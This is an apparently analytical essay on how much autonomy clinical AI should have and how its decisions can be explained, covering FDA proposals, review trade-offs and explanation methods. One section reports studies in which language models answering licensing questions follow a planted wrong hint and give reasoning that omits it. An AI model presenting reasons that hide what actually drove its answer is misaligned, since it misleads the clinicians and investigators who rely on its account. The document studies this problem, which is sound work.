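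Finally, patients can consent to treatment or refuse it. The woman in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test, and other people on the road generally have no say in whether a driverless car passes them. A patient usually bears most of the risk of a treatment, so someone with few options might reasonably accept an error rate that nobody would allow on a public street. But consent does not make the system safer, and the man with septic shock may be too ill to give it.

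The comparison with driving therefore supports a weaker version of the argument. As clinicians supervise AI less, they will catch fewer errors in time, so requirements should become stricter, but the medical field has to work out its own requirements. Hidden errors and the lack of a safe way to stop are reasons to make them stricter than those for driving. Consent is a reason to make them more flexible, but only for patients who can give it.

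### What a single number leaves out

Critics also object to putting automation on a single scale at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Applied to two ways of dosing a vasopressor, their scheme gives these profiles:

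| Function | Pump that holds a target pressure | AI Clinician's doses shown on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic; reads blood pressure | Automatic; takes 48 variables from the record |
| Analyzing it | Automatic but simple; compares pressure with the target | Automatic and complex; assigns the patient to one of 750 states |
| Selecting an action | Automatic, toward a target the clinician sets | Software recommends, doctor decides |
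| Carrying it out | Automatic | Manual; nurse resets the pump |

The pump ranks higher on a scale based on who acts, even though the on-screen software takes over more of the doctor's thinking. A buyer who compared only the levels would miss this. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. In Tempe, automating the driving left the operator to monitor the system, a job that people do badly.

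Systems used in health care tend to be uneven in this way. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* (Lopes, Faria and Santos, 2024) reviewed 43 studies and rated the components of each system separately. Components that made predictions tended to have high autonomy, while those that recommended actions left more to the user. The ratings used an older ten-level scale by Sheridan. At level 5 the system acts if a human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the system acts and then informs the human. The norepinephrine dose that rises after ten minutes unless the doctor objects fits level 6, but several of the newer scales have no clear place for it.

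Some social scientists object that numbering the driving levels from 0 to 5 makes more autonomy look like progress and reveals little about the conditions a system needs in order to work. A level can also describe a goal that a system has not reached. The NTSB reports that the car in Tempe was intended to be level 4, but on the night of the crash it depended on a human to brake in an emergency. Stade and colleagues do not treat the top of the scale as a goal. They doubt that therapy should ever be fully automated and expect systems that work with a therapist to be more appropriate for now.

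Defenders of a simple scale usually argue that people need a common vocabulary. The NTSB acknowledges that engineers, regulators and researchers often use the SAE levels as a reference point, but thinks the public may find them hard to relate to. In *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, PAVE, a campaign that educates the public about automated vehicles, proposes keeping the levels for engineering and using categories based on the driver's perspective in public discussion. Hospitals could similarly record the level and its scale in the technical file, and give the nurse a plain label on the pump, such as "approve every change" or "come when the alarm sounds." A short label does little harm as long as someone has worked out who approves, watches and takes over, and for which patients.

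### Nurse practitioners and trainees

Medicine also has experience letting people other than physicians make clinical decisions. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Some US states let them practice independently, some require an agreement to collaborate with a physician, and some require a physician's supervision. Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA assign each autonomous AI product to one of three similar arrangements.

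Their example is a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under the independent model, no physician has to oversee it. Under the collaborative model, a physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for children. Under the supervisory model, a physician reviews every decision before it takes effect, so the product is effectively an assistive system.

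The proposal is more specific than the driving levels about who oversees the product. Under the collaborative and supervisory models, the physician must work at the practice that uses the product, specialize in the relevant field and be trained to oversee it. A written protocol lists which functions are switched on, and a regulator can revoke it. The physician can also vary the oversight by patient, for example by letting the product treat straightforward high blood pressure but overseeing it more closely if the patient has recently had a heart attack.

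A physician who reviews only a sample of prescriptions can miss errors. If the product makes a random error in 1 percent of prescriptions, then 1,000 prescriptions contain about ten errors, and a physician who reads every tenth prescription will see about one of them. The other nine reach patients without review. This may be acceptable for ear infections if the errors are minor and the physician acts on the one they find.

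Morrell and colleagues expect independent AI to improve access and lower costs, because a research review found that independent nurse practitioners improve access without lowering the quality of care. This is the weakest part of the proposal. The nurses in those studies had completed professional training and licensing, which are a large part of why a state can trust a nurse to practice alone. Morrell and colleagues left both out of their framework as not directly relevant to oversight. Authorization to treat ear infections is evidence only that a product can treat ear infections. A nurse who looks into a child's ear may also notice a stiff neck, which can be a sign of meningitis.

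Software also differs from a nurse practitioner in scale, because it can treat many patients in many places at once, while a nurse practitioner treats one at a time. Morrell and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit, but a single fault can affect all those patients before anyone reviews a case. Nursing rules have no equivalent for software that keeps changing as it processes new data, so the proposal adds a separate rule under which the FDA would review some changes again. Liability is also unsettled, since a state can discipline a nurse who exceeds her authority but can't discipline a program.

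The comparison with a trainee doctor is useful mainly for the idea that autonomy can grow. A supervisor watches a trainee's first procedures closely, then lets her do the routine ones alone and adds harder ones as she improves. But a good trainee usually recognizes an unfamiliar case and asks for help, while software may give as definite an answer for a patient unlike any in its training data as it does for a typical one. A trainee also learns from being corrected, whereas a doctor can reject the same bad dose repeatedly without changing the software, unless the developer uses those rejections to retrain it. An update may also change how the software behaves, so that the hospital's earlier observations of it no longer apply.

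Driving is the better comparison for the vasopressor pump, because harm can develop within minutes and someone has to be ready to take over. The nurse practitioner's protocol suits software that renews prescriptions, where a named physician often has days to find a mistake before it does harm.

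## Choosing a level of autonomy from the harm an error would do

Software that renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets and software that runs a vasopressor pump could make the same number of mistakes but warrant very different levels of autonomy, because their mistakes do different amounts of harm. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices centers on this idea, which it presents as a grid with two axes.

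### The FDA's two axes

*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four positions on the activity axis: informational and non-directive, informational and action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and action-taking with full autonomy. A score for someone's future risk of heart disease is non-directive. A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is action-directing, and prescribing a drug or starting a set of hospital orders is action-taking.

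The consequences axis grades the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Software that only gives information can still rank high on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's reading of the FDA paper, reports that the FDA puts advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy low on the grid and puts advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, high on it.

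The FDA also considers software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke riskier than software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, given similar supervision. Clot-dissolving drugs can save brain tissue if a clot caused the stroke, but they can also cause fatal bleeding, and they are especially dangerous if bleeding caused the stroke. An unnecessary antibiotic usually does much less damage, although some patients have serious allergies. The confirmed diagnosis also matters because it leaves the software little to decide, whereas software that treated every sore throat could go wrong in many more ways.

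An output's classification depends on its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. A message becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even without the word "recommend," and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions. The FDA is considering placing measurements and laboratory tests higher on the consequences axis because users often cannot check them.

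The third position needs more detail before a hospital can use it. "Supervised" could mean that a doctor approves each order or that she watches while the software carries out the orders. The system is assistive only if she approves each order.

The FDA states that the paper containing the grid is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the director of the FDA's digital health center wants formal guidance to follow, but that could take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance after that.

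The FDA has also had few products to try the grid on. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI device. Innolitics counts one, an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025, in which a conversational program is built around a fixed protocol and supervised by a clinician.

### Criticism and public comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health care providers and companies. The AMA called for oversight based on risk, which is also the FDA's general approach.

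The most detailed objections to the grid come from business. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, supports having two axes but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The complaint is fair, because two FDA reviewers could easily disagree about where to place a device that tells a patient, "Your pressure has been above target for three weeks on this dose." The statement contains no instruction, but many patients would take it as one.

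The Chamber also worries that if a small change in wording moves a product into a square with much heavier requirements, companies will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually and the grid to guide evidence and risk management without becoming a new classification system. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid fits with the agency's existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

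The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing software as riskier is only partly right. A tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is much safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today, because a doctor sees the questions before anyone acts on them. But the FDA is cautious because patients often cannot tell when an output is wrong, and that applies to both tools.

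Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA could do under current law. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the overall approach would almost certainly need new legislation. According to FDA Law Blog, the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, and only those for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

FDA Law Blog also compares the axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomy makes harm more probable because fewer people can stop an error, but the probability also depends on how often the software errs, which the axes don't measure. A product that is wrong once in 50 decisions can therefore occupy the same square as one that is wrong once in 5,000. The FDA would assess performance separately, through a proposed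 competency test modeled on how physicians qualify.

### What the axes leave implicit

The grid's term "consequences" is vague, so anyone using the grid to choose a level of autonomy has to specify several things. One is whether stopping the treatment undoes the harm. A doctor can stop an antibiotic after two tablets with little harm, but stopping a clot-dissolving drug does not reverse a bleed that has already started.

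An error that can be reversed may still need to be corrected quickly. The effect of too much norepinephrine fades soon after the pump slows, but somebody has to slow the pump within minutes. Agler, an FDA official, lists among the risks of autonomy that software may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it (Agler (2026), slides for *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*).

The appropriate level of autonomy also depends on whether anyone would notice an error. A patient whose sore throat does not improve will probably call the clinic, but kidney damage from too much fluid can be mistaken for damage from the sepsis itself. Autonomy can make people less likely to notice errors. Agler warns that users who interact less with a device may lose track of what it and the patient are doing.

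Disagreement among experts also complicates the choice. If two good doctors would give the man with septic shock different amounts of fluid, a doctor who overrides the software may be replacing one defensible dose with another. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering comparing output that has no single correct answer with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician. Neither comparison helps much when the panel is evenly split. Review adds little if the options lead to similar outcomes, but if they put different things at risk, such as survival or kidney function, someone has to decide which matters more to this patient. That is a reason to keep a person in the decision.

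The harm from an error is hard to judge without knowing what care the patient would otherwise get. The alternative may be a specialist in the next room or a three-week wait.

### When review is worth having

Adding a human reviewer may not make a system safer, because the reviewer can also override correct decisions. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks all of them and catches 10 of the errors, but also wrongly overrides 1 percent of the 980 correct decisions, which adds 9.8 errors on average. Patients end up with an average of 19.8 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without review.

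Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and it ignores the wait for the reviewer. With both included, review reduces harm when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × K + D

Here p is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and H is the harm from an error that gets through. On the right side, f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides, K is the harm from a wrong override, and D is the average harm from waiting for review. In the example, with H and K both at 1 and D at 0, the left side is 0.0100 and the right side is 0.0098.

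Changing one or two of these numbers at a time gives very different answers. The totals below are units of harm per 1,000 decisions:

| Change to the example | Harm without review | Harm with review | Is review worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19.8 | Barely |
| The software's errors are 10 times as harmful | 200 | 109.8 | Yes |
| Wrong overrides are 10 times as harmful | 20 | 108 | No |
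| The reviewer catches 18 of the 20 errors | 20 | 11.8 | Yes |
| The reviewer catches 4 of the 20 errors | 20 | 25.8 | No |
| The software makes 5 errors instead of 20 | 5 | 12.5 | No |
| The software's errors are 10 times as harmful, and waiting costs each patient 0.1 units | 200 | 209.8 | No |

The severity of a possible error is the usual argument for review, and the second row supports it. But the third row could describe software that renews a drug the patient cannot safely go without. If the software typically errs by ordering a needless blood test and the reviewer typically errs by blocking the renewal, the reviewer's mistakes are more dangerous.

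A reviewer's skill includes leaving correct decisions alone. Because correct decisions outnumber errors by 49 to 1 in the example, small changes in the rate of wrong overrides have a large effect on total errors. Cutting that rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the total to about 11, slightly fewer than if the reviewer caught 18 errors instead of 10.

The assumed 1 percent may be generous. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues rejected correct advice about nine times in ten when their own answer was wrong. They were diagnosing images with advice, not approving orders, so their figures do not transfer directly. A hospital would have to measure both rates with its own reviewers.

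The sixth row implies that as software improves, a reviewer of constant skill has fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to spoil a correct decision. If software errors and wrong overrides are equally harmful, the reviewer stops being useful once the software's error rate drops below about 2 percent. If software errors are ten times as harmful, that threshold falls to about 0.2 percent. Severe consequences therefore justify reviewing much more accurate software, but not software with an arbitrarily low error rate.

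The stroke example is difficult because review delays treatment. A wrong clot-dissolving treatment can kill, which argues for review, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. In the last row, waiting does each patient only a hundredth of the harm of one software error, but the total harm outweighs the benefit of review because all 1,000 patients wait and only 10 gain. A hospital might help patients more by speeding up review than by choosing between review and no review.

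A clinician could also review fewer cases. Suppose the software passes on only its 100 most doubtful cases, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The same reviewer catches half of the 15 and wrongly overrides about one of the other 85 decisions. That leaves about 13 wrong decisions, compared with 19.8 when she reviews everything, and the other 900 patients do not wait for a review. This works only if the software can recognize its doubtful cases.

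The calculation has limits. Somebody has to decide how many needless blood tests equal one stroke, and reasonable people will differ. It also uses averages, so a rare fatal error can be obscured by many trivial ones unless each kind gets its own row. And it omits one benefit of review, which is revealing faults that the developer can then fix in every hospital. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterward, though, may find such faults just as well as approving each decision.

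### Why capability does not settle permission

The right level of autonomy depends on both how often software errs and how much harm each error does. A lower error rate reduces the expected harm in every row of the table. But software that errs once in 1,000 decisions does more expected harm than software that errs 20 times if its single error is more than 20 times as bad. A mediocre program might therefore be allowed to suggest dates for routine checkups without approval, while one that outperforms doctors on a test might still need approval before it starts a clot-dissolving drug.

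Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) discuss programs that carry out tasks in several steps in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and argue that developers should treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Their five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can work with a user who approves its important steps, just as the AI Clinician's doses can go to a screen or to a pump without any change in the model.

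US device regulation already works partly this way. Agler notes that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, so a moderate-risk device may need the FDA's most demanding form of approval.

The AMA's framework of October 13, 2026, for AI agents that perform clinical functions separates assessing an agent from granting it authority. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a health care provider first asks what function the AI performs, what shows that it can do so, and what happens if it fails. The provider then decides what the AI may do, who oversees it, and who is accountable. The framework is not binding. Its principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and kept through continued performance, so a hospital can extend or withdraw permission.

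Refusing to let software act autonomously needs justification as much as permitting it does. If the software would do less harm than the present arrangement, refusal harms patients too, and those patients are hard to identify. But test scores alone can't show that autonomy would do less harm. The developer also needs to know how the software performs on the hospital's own patients, how good the reviewers are, and who would take over when the software fails.

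### Scarce care and the role of physicians

The case for autonomy is most persuasive where no clinician is available to review the AI's decisions. At a November 2024 meeting of FDA advisers, Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device center, spoke of the promise of AI devices for communities that have lost clinicians and health facilities, RAPS reported. Agler gives the example of self-adjusting ventilators, which could let each caregiver look after more patients in a pandemic. In such settings, requiring a doctor to approve every decision may mean that many patients get no decision.

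Suppose that, in the earlier example, 1,000 people need treatment, the only clinician has time to review 300 cases, and each person who goes untreated suffers 0.05 units of harm. Mandatory review then produces about 6 units of harm among the 300 people treated and 35 among the other 700, or 41 in total. Autonomous software treats everyone and produces 20. If the software's errors are ten times as harmful, autonomy produces 200 units and mandatory review about 68. A shortage of clinicians makes autonomy more attractive, but it does not outweigh severe errors unless going without care also does severe harm.

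The patients who would gain the most access from autonomous care have the weakest fallback, because a town without a doctor also lacks someone to treat an allergic reaction or take the cases that the software escalates. These patients may also differ from those in the software's training data. Software can sometimes improve access without autonomy. If it gathers the history and drafts the prescription, the same clinician might be able to approve 900 cases instead of 300, provided she can still give each one real attention.

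*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA insists, in a framework released in August, that doctors remain central to patient care. The association distinguishes AI that supports care from the practice of medicine, and says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot hold a physician's license. There are good reasons for this view, since a physician may notice a problem that nobody asked the software about, can discuss with the patient which risks are worth taking, and can lose their license.

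The AMA represents physicians, who have an obvious interest in the answer, but that does not make its argument wrong. The argument's weakness is that "central" is vague enough to include a tired doctor approving hundreds of orders she has not read. If she catches 4 errors in 20 and blocks 1 percent of the good decisions, her involvement makes care worse. The October framework is more useful than the August slogan about doctors being central because it ties oversight to evidence and allows it to change.

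Both sides could accept AI autonomously renewing a prescription for a long-established blood pressure tablet in a town with few doctors, provided a clinician handles the doubtful cases and the patient can reach someone quickly. The vasopressor pump needs someone who can take over within minutes, even in an understaffed hospital. A shortage of bedside staff is therefore a better reason to transfer the patient than to let the pump run unwatched.

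## Deciding what must be explained and by what method

Suppose dosing software changes a patient's norepinephrine dose, or recommends a change. Four people may want to know why: the doctor judging that one recommendation, a manager deciding whether the hospital should buy the product, an investigator if the patient comes to harm, and the patient, who may contest the decision. An explanation that helps one of them can be useless to the others, so the purpose of an explanation should be decided before the method.

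### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A doctor needs to find out quickly whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Often the most useful information is simple, such as which blood pressure reading the software used and whether a test result was missing.

The manager has no particular patient in mind. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) lists what a hospital should know about a tool: its use case, its task, the performance it must reach, how it performs in different groups of patients, the conditions in which it works, and the plan for monitoring it. Nothing on the list requires an explanation of how the model reached an individual output.

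An investigator has to reconstruct events from the inputs, the software version, the output and what the screen displayed. *Faithfulness*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, matters most here, because a plausible but false reason could lead the investigator to blame the wrong person. A patient contesting a decision needs reasons he can dispute, such as one based on an error in his record.

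These needs change as autonomy rises:

| Who asks | Clinician approves each dose | Software changes the dose while a clinician watches | Software changes the dose unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Grounds for accepting or rejecting this dose | The software's goal and what it is doing now | A summary of the case when the software hands it over |
| Hospital | How clinicians and software perform together | Whether supervisors can spot and stop errors in time | How the software performs alone, and whether it recognizes cases it cannot handle |
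| Investigator | The recommendation, and the clinician's reasons for agreeing | What the supervisor could see, and when | A complete automatic record, since no clinician made notes on the decision |
| Patient | The clinician's own reasons | The reasons for the goal and for any failure to step in | Reasons from the organization that runs the software |

A case-level explanation can prevent an error only if someone reads it before the dose takes effect. At high autonomy nobody does, so oversight has to rely more on evidence gathered beforehand and records kept afterward. An explanation can still help during a handover. In the earlier example of a failed pressure sensor, the nurse spent four minutes working out what the pump had been doing. If a clear summary cut that to one minute, the takeover buffer would go from minus two minutes to plus one.

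### Models that people can read

The simplest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that people can read. A sepsis score might give two points for high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen) and one for low blood pressure, and raise an alert at three points. These rules are both the model and its explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model works.

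Inspecting what a model has learned can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers it. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

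Readable models can still be hard to understand. A score with 60 items is readable only in principle. A short score may depend on an input that nobody can interpret, such as a number from another program. Anyone can look up a dose in the AI Clinician's table, but a clustering algorithm defined the rows, so a doctor gets little idea of why her patient belongs in row 412 rather than row 413.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

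When a model is too complex to read, developers usually add an explanation afterward. One such method, *feature attribution*, assigns each input a share of the output. A popular version uses Shapley values, which come from a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Take an invented model that estimates a patient's risk of dying from lactate and blood pressure:

| Inputs the model has | Estimated risk |
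|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Lactate alone | 0.30 |
| Blood pressure alone | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The two inputs together raise the risk by 0.50, and the method has to divide that amount between them. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

- With lactate first, lactate adds 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30) and blood pressure then adds 0.30 (from 0.30 to 0.60).
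- With blood pressure first, blood pressure adds 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) and lactate then adds 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60).

Lactate's share is the average of 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. Blood pressure's share is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, which is 0.20. For any number of inputs *n*, the share of input *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. A model with 48 inputs has about 281 trillion groups, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the shares or use shortcuts.

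The shares always add up to the right total, but models that work differently can have the same shares. A second invented model gives a risk of 0.40 with lactate alone and 0.30 with blood pressure alone, and otherwise matches the first. Its shares are also 0.30 and 0.20, so a doctor could not tell the two models apart from their bar charts. Yet removing the lactate result lowers the risk to 0.20 in the first model and only to 0.30 in the second. In the first model, much of the risk comes from the combination of the two inputs, and the method splits that part evenly between them.

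"Without lactate" is also hard to define. Most models need some value, so the software fills in lactate results from other patients. A raised lactate gets a large share if those patients were healthy, but the same result in the same patient may get a small one if they were all in intensive care. Filling in one value at a time can also produce combinations that no real patient could have, and nobody knows whether the model's output for them means anything.

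LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the complex model on them and fits a simple model to the results. Its explanation depends on how it alters the copies. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that both LIME and SHAP identify influential inputs without showing what the model has learned about them. Either method could have reported that asthma mattered to the pneumonia model, but the doctor would still have had to work out that the model had attributed the benefit of good care to asthma itself.

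### Heat maps, counterfactuals and similar cases

A heat map applies the same idea to pixels, coloring the parts of a scan that most affected the output. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) discusses a map for a chest X-ray that a model had labeled as pneumonia. The bright region could mean that the model had detected fluid in the lung, but it could equally mean that the model had responded to the edge of the heart or to a texture produced by the X-ray machine. A radiologist who sees fluid there will tend to assume that the model detected it too.

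Some saliency maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced what a trained model had learned with random numbers, which made its predictions worthless. Several mapping methods still produced similar maps, because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. Buyers can ask sellers for the results of this test.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. This suits a patient who wants to contest a decision. If he is told "The software would have renewed your tablets if your record contained a kidney test from the past year", he can check whether a test is missing from his record or arrange to have one.

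But one output usually has many counterfactuals. If the first invented model raises an alert at a risk of 0.50, removing either the lactate result or the blood pressure reading makes the alert disappear. Software that displays only one of these counterfactuals makes a single input look like the whole reason. Some counterfactuals, such as being 20 years younger, are useless. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the patient's body, so a treatment that lowers lactate may not lower the risk of death.

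Software can also explain a recommendation by showing similar past cases. This would be fairly faithful for the AI Clinician, because it calculated its policy from what happened to patients in each state. A doctor could see how many patients in her patient's state got each dose and how many survived. These figures could also badly mislead her, since a higher dose may look deadly only because sicker patients received it. With other models, a separate program may choose the cases by its own measure of similarity, which may not match anything the model used.

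### Reasons written by a language model

Language models give reasons in ordinary sentences, often as a *chain of thought*, a series of steps written out before the answer. These reasons read like a colleague's, but the model generates them as text that may not reflect what determined the answer.

Researchers test this by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change together. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used this test on medical licensing questions, with 50 responses per question. It compared how much each detail of a case affected a model's answers with how much the model's explanations implied that the detail mattered. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, and a score near 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range (0.18 to 0.77), and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. In one case,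 the patient's mental state on arrival was among the strongest influences on a model's answer, but the model seldom mentioned it in its explanations.

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 licensing questions. The models answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly. The team then redacted the material behind one stated reasoning step at a time and asked again. Only about 10 percent of these redactions changed the answer.

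This result is weaker than it sounds because, if a fever and a cough both point to pneumonia, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made correct answers wrong, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT-5, which had just eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

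Their second test is more convincing. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for those choices, and the other two almost never did. It may be reasonable to defer to someone who claims to know the answer, but an honest explanation would mention that. In a clinic, the hint could be the words "probably anxiety" in a referral note, and the model could then give a page of apparently independent reasoning that concludes the patient has anxiety. By contrast, moving the correct answer to the same position in every worked example had almost no effect on the models' choices.

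Agreement between answers is a poor substitute for such tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 licensing questions and found that consistent answers and consensus can hide reasoning that differs or that the model constructed afterward. A hospital that trusts a result because three models agree has therefore learned little about their reasons. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of existing tests, identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap and the redaction experiment as the closest thing to a solution so far.

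All of this evidence comes from exam questions, and developers have since replaced the models tested. A hospital can run the same kind of test on the version it plans to use. It could change only the kidney results in copies of real records and compare the model's answers before and after. If the recommended dose changes but the stated reasons never mention the kidneys, the reasons are unfaithful.

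Unfaithful reasons, which don't reflect how the software reached its recommendation, can still be of some use to the doctor. If the software cites a line in the record and a passage in a guideline, she can check whether they support the dose. A good justification of this kind may be all she needs to decide. It is not enough for an investigator, who has to know how the software actually arrived at the dose.

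### Is an explanation necessary?

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that adding explanations to an opaque model is a mistake. If such an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She finds that they often perform about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age and laboratory results.

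Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones, particularly with images and free text, though Rudin describes readable designs for images too. Suppose an opaque model makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions and the best readable one makes 30. If clinicians approve each decision, the readable model is worth choosing only if reading it helps them correct over ten more errors than they would with the opaque model. If the software acts alone, all ten additional errors reach patients. But developers can inspect the readable model for faults like the asthma rule before release, which matters more when nobody will check its decisions afterward.

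London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that tested accuracy should take priority over explainability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of its mechanism. Doctors accept both drugs because there is evidence that they help. London adds that plausible theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be ineffective or harmful. Insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy could therefore hurt patients.

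The asthma case is the best reply to this. The model's prediction was accurate, and the rule that made it dangerous would have improved its score in a test on old records. The problem is more general for treatment, because there may be no agreed correct dose against which to measure accuracy. London's standard then requires trials that measure patient outcomes. A trial could also have exposed the asthma rule, but some patients might have been harmed first, whereas reading the model exposed the rule without putting anyone at risk.

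London has since helped develop a broader position with McCradden and other coauthors. They reject the assumption that understanding how a model made a prediction is enough to use it responsibly. They cite research in which clinicians often felt no need to know how a model reached its predictions but held false beliefs about what it could do. This suggests that many clinicians would gain more from a clear account of a system's limits than from a chart of its inputs.

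Ghassemi and colleagues also distrust explanations added afterward, at least for decisions about individual patients. They object that readers have to interpret these explanations themselves, and tend to do so in ways that confirm what they already think. They accept that developers can use the same methods to look for faults across many cases. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, say these explanations produce "ersatz understanding." They add that such explanations do little for accountability, and argue that regulators should focus on whether a system is safe and effective.

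Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) examine explainability from technical, legal, medical, ethical and patient perspectives in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* and conclude that clinical decision support without it threatens core values of medicine. Developers need explanations to detect models that are right for the wrong reasons, doctors need them to judge advice they will be held responsible for, and patients need them to take part in decisions about their care.

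These are good reasons to want explanations, but they are not evidence that the available methods provide them. A patient who agrees to treatment because of a false account of the software's reasoning has not meaningfully taken part in the decision. But critics have not shown that every imperfect explanation is worthless. An explanation that is sometimes wrong could still help doctors reject bad advice, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

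A developer can satisfy most of these authors by trying a readable model first and keeping it if it performs about as well. If an opaque model is clearly better, the case for using it should rest on trials and a clear statement of its limits. Case-level explanations should come with evidence that they are faithful, and showing no explanation is better than showing an untested one.

### The FDA's test of independent review

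In the United States, explanation matters most in deciding whether software counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision support software from that category, so the FDA does not regulate it as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from January 29, sets out four criteria that exempt software must meet. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as records and guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

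The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion disclose the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. This applies regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary.

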